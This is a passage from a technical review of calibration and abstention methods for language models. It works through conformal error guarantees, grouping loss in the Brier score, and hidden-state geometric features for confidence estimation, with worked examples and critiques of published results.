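For correctness, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule. The probability that an answer is right, given that the system answered, is the probability of answering when right, times the probability of being right, divided by the probability of answering. They put 1 − β, c/n and the upper limit from the previous paragraph into this formula, which gives

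P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose the model gets c = 400 of the 1,000 calibration questions right and the system answers half. If the threshold keeps 70% of the right answers, the bound is 0.7 / 0.501 × 0.4, or about 0.56. If it keeps 90%, the bound is about 0.72. Random scores would keep half of the right answers and give 0.40, the model's overall accuracy. A perfect ranking would keep all of them and give 0.80, because only 400 of the 500 answered questions can be right.

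The share answered is close to 50% in all four cases. This is guaranteed for any score fixed in advance, even a random number, as long as there are no ties.

A better ranking only raises the level of correctness that the method can guarantee. A strictly increasing map of the score can't raise it, because the order stays the same.

### The observed accuracy is not the true one

The weak step is treating c/n as the probability that the next answer is right. Xu and colleagues justify this by exchangeability, but exchangeability only implies that c/n equals the model's accuracy on average over many calibration sets. If there is a single calibration question and the model gets it right, c/n is 1, and this step would give the next answer a 100% chance of being right.

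With 400 right out of 1,000, the error is smaller but still matters. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy is 0.374. Using 0.374 instead of c/n = 0.4 lowers the two bounds from 0.56 to 0.52 and from 0.72 to 0.67.

This repair is incomplete because 1 − β comes from the same data. The inequality behind it holds for a level chosen in advance, but the method chooses the level after counting the right answers below τ. The bound is therefore barely lower than a plain average. When 1 − β is 0.9, about 361 of the 501 calibration answers at or below the threshold are right, which gives an accuracy of 0.721 and a bound of 0.719. The standard error of that accuracy is 0.02, about ten times the difference, so the bound would exceed the true accuracy at the threshold for nearly half of all calibration sets.

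Xu and colleagues checked the bound with Gemma-3-4B on SimpleQuestions-Wikidata, using perplexity as the score. Correctness stayed above the bound over a wide range of thresholds. They ran their abstention experiments on 1,000 random splits of the data. If the rates in this check are averages over such splits, they don't show how often the bound fails on a single split, which is all a team has when it deploys a system.

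A strict guarantee is easy to get because the method sets τ from the scores without using the labels. If the questions are independent draws from one source, the number of correct answers among the 500 below τ follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. If 360 of the 500 answers are right, the accuracy is at least 0.685 with 95% confidence, and if 280 are right, it is at least 0.52. These bounds are about four percentage points below the observed accuracy and need no extra labels.

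### Valid and efficient thresholds

A threshold is valid if it meets its stated error limit, for example that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong. It is efficient if it meets that limit while allowing as many questions as possible to be answered. Validity comes from the labelled data and the statistical procedure used to set the threshold, while efficiency depends heavily on how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

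Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, state that their procedures are valid whichever score is used. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which covers language models that grade other models' answers, adds that a score that better separates right from wrong allows more answers at the same risk. With a useless score and a model that is right 40% of the time, a valid procedure with a 10% error limit would have to abstain on nearly everything.

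*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared a trained selector with a calibrated confidence filter on Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got a smaller share of them wrong, but the paper does not treat this as evidence of reliable abstention across datasets.

### Guarantees on the error rate among answers

Conformal risk control, an older and more general method, avoids the problem with c/n by bounding something else. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use it to limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. They choose the loosest threshold at which

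(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a system can meet it even if many of its answers are wrong. For example, a system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong meets a 10% limit. Bai and Jin consider such a limit natural for a fixed risk budget, such as a total number of mistakes per month. When each answer given has to be reliable, they recommend limiting the average risk per answer instead.

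The error rate among answered questions is harder to control because loosening the threshold can raise or lower it, depending on whether the added answers are right. The standard proof for conformal risk control requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold loosens, and *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition the guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount.

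Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use the Clopper–Pearson bound to choose a threshold. For each candidate, they count the calibration answers that score below it and the errors among them, then compute an upper bound on the error rate. They choose the loosest threshold whose bound meets the limit. With 100 answers below the threshold and a 10% limit at 95% confidence, at most four can be errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same method. But the Clopper–Pearson bound covers one threshold chosen without looking at the labels, and trying many makes it more likely that one passes by chance. A strict version can divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the candidate thresholds, or test a fixed list from strictest to loosest and stop at the first that fails.

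Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, set out to keep more answers with a weaker kind of guarantee, one that holds on average over calibration sets instead of for 95% of them. Their rule takes the loosest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / answers ≤ limit,

where both counts come from the calibration set. With 100 answers and a 10% limit, it allows nine errors. They report that this kept about 9% more acceptable answers on TriviaQA than methods based on confidence bounds.

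The proof does not hold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample, an artificial population of answers in four bands of uncertainty. Zhiyuan Wang is first author on both papers. In the counterexample, with 25 calibration answers and a limit of 20%, the LEC rule produces an error rate of 20.8%. This small violation refutes the guarantee, which was meant to hold for every population.

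How large can such violations get? Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bounds them by how far the threshold moves when one data point drops out. If K is the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking, the extra error for a limit ε is at most

2 · max(ε, 1 − ε) · E[K] / (n + 1).

With a 10% limit, 1,000 calibration answers and an average K of 5, this excess is 0.009. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the ranking is reasonable, because the running error rate then crosses the limit cleanly instead of hovering around it. Ranking therefore somewhat affects how tight a guarantee can be, as well as efficiency. Wang, Ye and colleagues object that the excess is an average over all questions, so the error rate among answered questions can exceed the limit by the excess divided by the share answered. Their algebra is right. If the system answers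 a tenth of the questions, 0.009 becomes 0.09.

The paper's own method, SC-LEC, first uses separate labels to certify a safe starting threshold and measure how far its error rate is below the limit. It then loosens the threshold to admit more calibration answers, up to the number this margin can cover even if they are all wrong. The table shows results for the tighter of the method's two versions at a 20% limit, giving the share of questions answered and then the error rate among them. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

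| Model and dataset | LEC | Safe starting threshold | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 100.0% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ARC-Challenge | 99.9% / 4.7% | 93.3% / 2.6% | 99.9% / 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 34.7% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 0.4% / 12.2% |

LEC stayed close to the limit or well below it on real questions, despite the gap in its proof. SC-LEC answered far fewer questions in three of the four rows, partly because of the choice of starting threshold. On CommonsenseQA, SC-LEC answered almost everything with a looser starting threshold that also passed certification, and its error rate was 16.0%. Learn then Test, an established method that applies statistical tests to candidate thresholds, answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also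 gives a high-probability guarantee for the deployed threshold, so it looks like the better default.

The shares on TriviaQA are low mainly because the models knew fewer of the answers, which left less room below the limit. No choice of threshold can make up for that. Ranking was not the main problem, since AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85 on both TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA.

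## When does a score leave out information that other features carry?

A score leaves out information when another feature can distinguish between answers that have the same score but different chances of being correct. No function of the score alone can recover that information. Splitting the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, into components shows how much error the omission adds.

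### Splitting the Brier score

Take an answer with confidence c and outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Let r be the share of right answers among all answers with that confidence. Let q be this answer's own chance of being right, given its confidence and whatever other features we choose to measure. Then

c − y = (c − r) + (r − q) + (q − y).

Squaring the right side gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products average to zero. Among answers with the same confidence, c − r is constant and r − q averages zero, because r is the mean of q. Among answers with the same features, q − y averages zero, because a share q of them are right. The last square averages q(1 − q), so

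Brier = E[(c − r)²] + E[(r − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

These terms are, in order, the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible noise. A one-score map can remove only the calibration loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) accordingly defines calibration error as the amount by which the best possible post-processing lowers the loss, and calls the remainder refinement error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) derives the same three-way split for every proper loss, including log loss. A loss is proper if it is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability.

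How much loss is irreducible depends on the chosen features. Someone who can look up Einstein's birth year, for example, has no uncertainty about whether "1879" is right. Adding informative features therefore moves part of the loss from the noise term to the grouping term, where a calibrator can reduce it.

### The most that a feature can add

Suppose the score is already calibrated, so c = r, and we add a feature X. The best estimate from both is p = P(correct | c, X). The Brier score falls from the average of r(1 − r) to the average of p(1 − p), and the difference is

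largest possible improvement = E[ Var( p | c ) ].

This is the variance of p among answers with the same confidence, averaged over all confidence levels. If answers with the same confidence always have the same p, X adds nothing, however well it predicts errors on its own.

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Half of the questions are about capital cities, where its true chance of being right is 1.0, and half are about the heights of mountains, where it is 0.6. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are right, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two true chances each lie 0.2 from the mean, so their variance is 0.04. Predicting each topic's true chance instead lowers the Brier score by that amount, to 0.12, and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81.

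Accuracy limits the possible improvement. The variance can't exceed r(1 − r), where r is the accuracy, so it is at most 0.16 when 80% of the answers are right and 0.0475 when 95% are.

Calibrating a score can discard information. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) separates the loss already in the score from the extra loss that arises when the best order-preserving map pools scores. In the earlier example of three equal bins with accuracies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, isotonic regression pools the last two at their average, 0.55. The pooled score is calibrated, but each of those bins is now 0.15 from its true accuracy, which adds 0.0225 to the squared error on two thirds of the answers, or 0.015 overall.

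A better Brier score does not always lead to better decisions. With the earlier penalties of 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, an answer needs at least a 90% chance of being right. If its confidence is 0.8 everywhere, the system withholds everything, for a total penalty of 1,000 per 1,000 questions. Once it knows the topic, it can answer the questions about capitals, and the penalty falls to 500. But if the penalty for an error is only 2, both topics are above the 50% limit, and knowing the topic changes no decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves the general formula. For answers with the same score,

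gain per answer = error penalty × ( w · (q⁺ − t) − max(0, r − t) ),

where t is the lowest acceptable chance of being right, w is the share of these answers whose true chance is at least t, and q⁺ is the average chance within that share. With the penalty of 10, this is 10 × (0.5 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.5 per answer. The gain is zero unless the true chances fall on both sides of t.

### Estimating the grouping loss

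Nobody observes q, since each answer is simply right or wrong. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, introduced an estimator that replaces individual chances with averages over regions:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence. Fifteen bins are typical.
2. In each bin, use half of the answers to grow a decision tree on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The tree looks for regions with different shares of right answers.
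3. With the other half, compute the share of right answers μⱼ in each region and the share r in the whole bin.
4. Average (μⱼ − r)² over the regions, weighted by their number of answers nⱼ.
5. Subtract the amounts that chance and the width of the bin would produce anyway.

If a bin with an accuracy of 0.7 splits into equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, it contributes 0.01 before the subtraction.

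The correction for chance, in a bin of n answers, is

Σ (nⱼ/n) · μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Without a correction for sampling noise, the estimated grouping loss for two regions of 30 answers, both with a true accuracy of 0.7, would average 0.0035, although the true loss is zero. Wide bins also inflate the estimate, because they mix answers that the score already distinguishes. Calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 have a variance of 0.021 within a single bin covering that range, compared with 0.0004 in a bin one fifteenth wide.

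The result is a lower bound because accuracy can still vary inside a region. So a low estimate may just mean the tree split the answers in the wrong places.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most had substantial grouping loss that isotonic regression did not remove. The classifiers had little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that matched questions to topics had grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in training, but there was no evidence of any on the five it had seen.

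### Birth dates, founders and composers

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues extended the method to models that write answers in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They turned facts from the knowledge base YAGO into questions about people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of music, with about 10,000 facts for each of these three relations. They used half of the questions for fitting and half for testing.

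They tested two confidence scores, verbalized confidence and SelfCheckGPT, on Llama and Mistral models that are now several generations old. SelfCheckGPT samples more answers to the same question and lowers the confidence when they contradict the original answer.

Mistral-7B's confidence in the birth dates it gave for people, as measured by SelfCheckGPT, looked close to calibrated overall. When Chen and colleagues split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibration was also better for famous people than for obscure ones.

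To correct this, they grew a decision tree with eight leaves on the model's top-layer representation of each question and fitted a separate isotonic regression in each leaf. The table compares this with a single isotonic regression for all questions. The Brier scores in the table are half the published ones, which must count the right and wrong classes separately because some exceed 1.

| Model, score and relation | Measure | Raw | One map | One map per group |
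|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verbalized, composers | Brier | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| | Calibration loss | 0.473 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT, composers | Brier | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| | Calibration loss | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT, birth dates | Brier | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
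| | Calibration loss | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The single map removes nearly all of the calibration loss, as the theory predicts, and in the first case it leaves the grouping loss almost unchanged. In the LLaMA-7B case, the grouping loss seems to double after calibration, but most of that increase is probably an artefact of the estimator. The Brier score minus the calibration loss must equal the grouping loss plus noise, and that difference rose by only 0.003, while the estimated grouping loss rose by 0.021. The tree must therefore have missed much of the grouping loss in the raw scores.

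The low grouping loss in the last column is weak evidence by itself, because the same kind of tree, on the same representations, both defines the groups and measures the loss. The Brier score is a fairer test. It was lower with one map per group in all 17 comparisons, but the median improvement over a single map was only 0.005. There is little to gain when a calibrated score already has almost no measurable grouping loss, as with the birth dates in the table. The method also had no advantage on the open-ended questions of TruthfulQA and a medical dataset.

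### Why an ideal classifier would leave nothing out

Calibration methods for ordinary classifiers have mostly worked with the predicted probability alone. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, explain when that is justified. Let f* be the function of the input x that minimizes log loss, out of all possible functions and over the entire population instead of a sample. Then f*(x) is the true probability P(y = 1 | x), and

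y is independent of x, given f*(x).

Every input with f*(x) = 0.8 has exactly an 80% chance of belonging to the positive class. Further facts about the input can't separate these cases into ones more or less likely to be positive, so the grouping loss is zero.

Real classifiers meet neither condition exactly, and the grouping loss on ImageNet-R shows that the shortfall can be large. Language models have the additional problem that they are trained to assign a high probability to the next token in a text, whereas the calibrator has to predict whether an answer is true. Liu and colleagues prove that if the true probability of the label does not minimize a loss, the independence fails in some populations.

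The proof shows only that information can be missing, not how much is missing for any particular model. A more concrete reason to expect grouping loss is that models can assign popular misconceptions token probabilities as high as those of well-known facts.

Liu and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much information hidden activations add. They trained random forests to predict correctness from token probabilities and entropies, with and without the activations, for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Adding the activations raised AUROC in all 12 comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.140, with a median of about 0.03. The largest gain was for LLaMA2-7B on CoQA, from 0.667 to 0.807. Except on the multiple-choice questions, the correctness labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, so mutual bias may account for some of the gain.

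The missing information can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. On TriviaQA, random forests predicted the correctness of LLaMA2-7B's answers better with features from Gemma-7B (AUROC 0.925) than with LLaMA2-7B's own features (0.897).

### Learning where confidence is wrong

Group-wise methods need groups, and the obvious ones may not match the places where a model's confidence is off. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead estimate a signed error for every input,

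δ(x) = E[ y − c | x ],

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident.

A single answer says little about δ, because y − c is either 1 − c or −c. The method therefore averages over similar inputs. A small neural network φ turns the model's last hidden state for the prompt into a vector of 128 numbers, and the estimate for an input x is

δ̂(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

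Nearby training examples get a weight close to 1 and distant ones a weight close to 0. Training adjusts φ to make the average of δ̂² as large as possible. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors cancel and δ̂ is near zero, so training pushes the network to move them apart. Isolating every example would also raise the average, because δ̂ would then equal that example's own error. To prevent this, a penalty applies when the weights in a neighbourhood add up to less than 20. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose the remaining settings by the Brier score of c + δ̂ on separate validation data.

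The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. Confidence looked nearly calibrated overall because the errors cancelled, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

They then applied it to twelve base models, which had no chat training, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Three of the four datasets were multiple-choice tests. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model had to predict which of two responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, they formed two sets of test inputs, one with δ̂ below −0.05 and one with δ̂ above 0.05. The worst-slice gap is the larger of the two sets' calibration errors minus the calibration error on the whole test set.

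The learned representation gave a positive gap in 80% of the combinations, while distances between the raw hidden states gave one in only 58%. Neighbourhoods of raw hidden states mostly showed the same general overconfidence. Hidden states can therefore hold information about errors that the distances between them do not reveal, and extracting it here required correctness labels.

Even a tiny gap counts as positive, though, and searching for the worst slice can produce one by chance. For six of the combinations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels and repeated the search 20 times. The real gaps ranged from 0.049 to 0.135, compared with averages of 0 to 0.063 after shuffling. Each real gap exceeded its average after shuffling by at least 0.04, so these six are very unlikely to be noise. They had picked the six for their moderate or high variation, so this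 result can't be extended to all of the 80%. The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations, where the worst slice held an average of 41% of the test examples.

A gap also doesn't prove that the score lacks information. The signed error has two parts:

q − c = (r − c) + (q − r).

Only q − r is grouping loss. Suppose a model is underconfident whenever it states 0.4 and overconfident whenever it states 0.9. The search would find two miscalibrated slices, although a one-score map could correct both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore compared their correction, a learned field, with isotonic regression and temperature scaling. These two one-score methods improved calibration overall, but they were less consistent within the slices and often worsened calibration on answers that were already well calibrated. The learned field improved calibration in both the underconfident and overconfident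 slices without this side effect, and its lead over isotonic regression was larger where the field varied more. This suggests real grouping loss, though the evidence is weaker because the same field both defines the slices and corrects them.

### One map per group

*Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) proposes a simpler method, group isotonic regression binning (GIRB), which clusters the embeddings of questions and answers and then fits an isotonic regression in each cluster. Unlike Chen and colleagues' decision tree, the clustering doesn't use correctness labels, so it can't overfit them, but the resulting groups may be unrelated to errors.

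On MMLU, GIRB had a better Brier score than six other calibrators in all four settings tested, which combined two models with two ways of asking for confidence. It had the lowest within-group calibration error in three of them. Its Brier advantage over ordinary Platt scaling was small, with 1 − Brier rising by an average of 90.1% for GIRB and 88.9% for Platt scaling. Platt scaling had the lowest overall calibration error in every setting.

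The selective answering measure on which GIRB appears to do much better is misleading because it averages accuracy over confidence thresholds from 0 to 1. Changing the confidence scale therefore changes the result, even if the ranking stays the same. Platt scaling, which normally preserves the ranking, lowered the measure by 70% on average.

In another test, which used human ratings of summaries as the target, GIRB reduced calibration error from 0.017 to 0.007 but raised the Brier score from 0.052 to 0.060. The new scores matched the ratings better on average, even though individual scores tended to be further off. This can happen when small groups produce noisy calibration maps or when pooling removes useful differences.

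Groups can also overlap: a question may be about both medicine and history and also have a long answer. Multicalibration requires the estimates to be calibrated within every chosen group, including overlapping ones. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this to estimates of whether a model's answer is right. If every input had its own group, a multicalibrated estimate would equal the true probability for each input, and the grouping loss would be zero. No dataset has enough labels for that, so the choice of groups determines which differences the method can correct.

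### The fixed-score test

A feature can predict errors well and still add nothing to a score. If it is only a noisy copy of the model's confidence, its AUROC on all answers may be high, but it won't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. Anyone with labelled answers can test this:

1. Reduce the feature to one number per answer. For a whole hidden state, train a probe on one part of the labelled answers and use the rest for the steps below.
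2. Sort the answers by the existing score and cut them into narrow bands.
3. Within each band, count the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the share of them that the feature ranks correctly, with ties as half. This share is the feature's AUROC at a nearly fixed score.
4. Add up the counts over all bands.
5. Shuffle the feature's values within each band many times, and check how often the shuffled feature does as well.
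6. Repeat with narrower bands. If the advantage shrinks toward nothing, it came from differences in the score inside the bands.

Here is a made-up example with 600 answers. Each cell in the middle columns describes 100 of them.

| Confidence band | Right when the feature is low | Right when the feature is high | AUROC within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.9 | 95 | 85 | 0.64 |
| About 0.7 | 80 | 60 | 0.62 |
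| About 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

Across all bands, the feature ranks 12,500 of 22,000 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.57. Shuffling would produce a result this high only about three times in 1,000, so the feature almost certainly adds information. But it adds little, because the variance of accuracy within the bands averages 0.0042 (0.0033 after correcting for chance), while the Brier score of the calibrated confidence is 0.183. The size of the gain matters as well as its significance, whether the candidate is a topic label, answer length or a geometric feature of the hidden states.

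Another version of the test compares a predictor that uses the existing scores with one that also uses the new feature. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for hidden states with a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task where the label depended on whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base. All four intervals lay above zero. Hidden states added less on the identifier task because the existing predictor was already close to perfect there, even though hidden states alone detected errors better on that task than on the multiple-choice questions.

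The comparison also depends on what else the existing predictor includes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with predictors based on the prompt, the strongest of which used the question's category as a stand-in for difficulty. The probe's accuracy at predicting correctness was 2.4 percentage points higher across all items and 2.5 points lower within one category of obscure questions, and both differences were within the noise. Much of what a hidden state adds to a confidence score may therefore be information about the question's difficulty, which a team could get more easily from a topic label.

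Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that reuse the same layers several times. Across questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a predictor that already included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The test should therefore be run within questions if the goal is to choose the best of several sampled answers, and across questions if the goal is to decide which answers to withhold.

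## What do geometric features of hidden states add?

A language model builds its answer layer by layer, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the final probabilities. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then adds its own update to the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into logits and then probabilities.

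Different sequences of updates can add up to nearly the same final state, and different final states can produce the same MSP, so information can be lost at both steps. If the updates tend to differ between right and wrong answers, measuring them can distinguish the two even when their MSP is the same. Eusebi and colleagues suggest that some representations develop steadily, while others form late or partly reverse before they settle.

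They and Xu et al. both build their features on the MLP updates because earlier research found much of a model's factual knowledge in the MLPs.

### Contribution, rotation and alignment

Xu and colleagues start from the idea that an answer is more likely to be right if stored knowledge did a lot to shape it. Let ẽ be a token's hidden state after attention and m the MLP's update, so that the new state is e = ẽ + m. The MLP's contribution is

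contribution = a / (a + b), with a = max(0, ‖e‖ − ‖ẽ‖) and b = max(0, ‖e‖ − ‖m‖),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose ẽ is (3, 1), which has a length of 4 by this measure. An update of (1, 1) gives e = (4, 2), with a length of 6, so a = 2, b = 4 and the contribution is 1/3. An update of (−1, 1) gives e = (2, 2), which is no longer than ẽ, so the contribution is 0.

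Rotation is the angle between ẽ and e. The update of (1, 1) turns the state by 8°, while the update of (−1, 1) turns it by 27° even though its contribution is zero. Contribution alone would miss this change in direction, so there is good reason to record both.

The direction of the hidden state determines which token the model ranks first, and lengthening the state leaves that ranking unchanged. Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a state can turn without changing the top token, but the printed limit is too large by a factor of √2. For example, take two tokens whose output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and a state that points 40° from the first vector toward the second. By the formula, the state can turn 7° before the top token changes, but the second token overtakes the first after 5°. The mistake doesn't affect the method, which uses the angles only as features.

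A large update can also add false information. The third kind of measurement, alignment, therefore compares each state with two average directions, one from reference questions that the model answered correctly and one from those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues call the first group "in-distribution" and the second "out-of-distribution". These names are misleading, because a model can wrongly answer a question that closely resembles its training data.

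They take these measurements after each MLP and again after the next layer's attention, which can carry the effect of MLP updates from earlier tokens to the current one. This gives L MLP steps and L − 1 attention steps in a model with L layers. Each step yields a contribution, a rotation and two alignment angles, so every token has 4(2L − 1) = 8L − 4 features, or 252 in a 32-layer model.

On the reference questions, the product of contribution and rotation was higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, as Xu and colleagues had predicted. Right answers were also closer than wrong ones to the average direction of right answers. This second check is partly circular because the averages were computed from the same reference answers. Even if someone split the answers into two random groups, each group would lie slightly closer to its own average than to the other's.

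### From 252 features to two distances

A calibrator with 252 inputs per token could easily overfit, so Xu and colleagues reduce them to two. They compute the mean and covariance of the features separately for tokens from correct and incorrect answers. For each new token, they then compute the Mahalanobis distance to the correct group (d_corr) and to the incorrect group (d_inc). A token that resembles those in correct answers should have a small d_corr and a large d_inc.

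If the features were normally distributed in each group, the two distances would contain all the information the features hold about a token's group. Real features won't be exactly normal, so reducing them to two distances may lose some of that information. The reduction also needs a lot of data, because a covariance matrix for 252 features has 31,878 distinct entries and tokens from the same answer are not independent examples.

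The boosted trees use d_corr and d_inc to adjust each token's original probability, and the perplexity formula then combines the adjusted values. Correctness labels therefore affect the average directions, the two distances and the trees.

The method doesn't require the model to generate extra answers, but Xu and colleagues' calculation compares every pair of tokens in every layer, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. The features use only the comparisons for the positions from which the model generates its answer. An implementation that computed only those comparisons could avoid most of the computation when the prompt is long and the answer is short.

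### Results against the raw scores

The table compares the AUROC of the geometric method with that of the best raw score for each model and dataset.

| Dataset | Gemma-3-4B: best raw | Gemma-3-4B: geometric | LLaMA-3.2-3B: best raw | LLaMA-3.2-3B: geometric | LLaMA-3-8B: best raw | LLaMA-3-8B: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
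| TruthfulQA | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| SciQ | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The geometric method has the highest AUROC in 17 of the 18 cases and ties for the highest in the other. On average, its AUROC is 0.07 higher than that of the best raw score and 0.11 higher than that of perplexity, the score it adjusts. The first comparison favours the raw scores, because nobody would know in advance which would do best on a new dataset. Fitting the same calibrator to the raw scores did not raise their AUROC to the geometric method's level.

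The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, at 0.13 to 0.18. A model may be confident in the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets, which may be why features from inside the model helped most there. The test set is small, but the gains were similar for all three models.

Using hidden states does not guarantee a good score. ATRMD also applies Mahalanobis distances to hidden states, token by token, but its average AUROC in the same experiments was only 0.55. Performance depends heavily on which measurements a method uses and how it combines them.

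Xu and colleagues shuffled one signal at a time between test examples, without retraining, to find out which signals the method relies on. Shuffling the contributions, the rotations or either set of alignment angles lowered AUROC and AUPRC by similar amounts, averaged over all models and datasets. They conclude that the four signals matter about equally.

The test shows that the trained system uses all four signals, but not that it needs them all. If two signals carry the same information, shuffling either one can hurt performance, even though a system retrained without it might do just as well. Shuffling also creates combinations of features that never occur in real answers, which can inflate both Mahalanobis distances. Retraining the system without each signal in turn would be a better test.

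### Eleven measurements of a path

Eusebi and colleagues study multiple-choice questions, so they need only one position in the text, the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose a letter. They record the MLP update m_ℓ at each layer ℓ and add the updates up:

s_ℓ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_ℓ.

The sums trace a path that ends at s_L. The path leaves out everything that attention adds, so s_L is not the model's final hidden state.

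Two example paths show what the features measure. A straight path has the updates (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), while a detour has (0, 3), (4, 0) and (0, −3). Both end at (4, 0). The table gives each feature's value at the third update.

| Group | Feature | Definition at layer ℓ | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Relative update magnitude | length of m_ℓ / average update length | 0.75 | 0.9 |
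| | Cumulative path fraction | share of the total path length covered so far | 1 | 1 |
| Local shape | Consecutive cosine | cos(m_ℓ₋₁, m_ℓ) | 1 | 0 |
| | Curvature | 1 − consecutive cosine | 0 | 1 |
| | Update-state alignment | cos(m_ℓ, s_ℓ₋₁) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Endpoint | Direction to final | cos(s_ℓ, s_L) | 1 | 1 |
| | Update to final | cos(m_ℓ, s_L) | 1 | 0 |
| | Signed final support | same value as update to final | 1 | 0 |
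| | Contradictory support | size of update to final if negative, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Orthogonal mass fraction | √(1 − cos²(m_ℓ, s_L)) | 0 | 1 |
| Efficiency | Cumulative coherence | length of s_ℓ / path length so far | 1 | 0.4 |

The eleven features contain only seven separate measurements. Signed final support and update to final are numerically identical, and curvature is 1 minus the consecutive cosine. Contradictory support and orthogonal mass fraction are calculated from update to final, but they still help a linear model by letting it respond differently to positive, negative and sideways updates.

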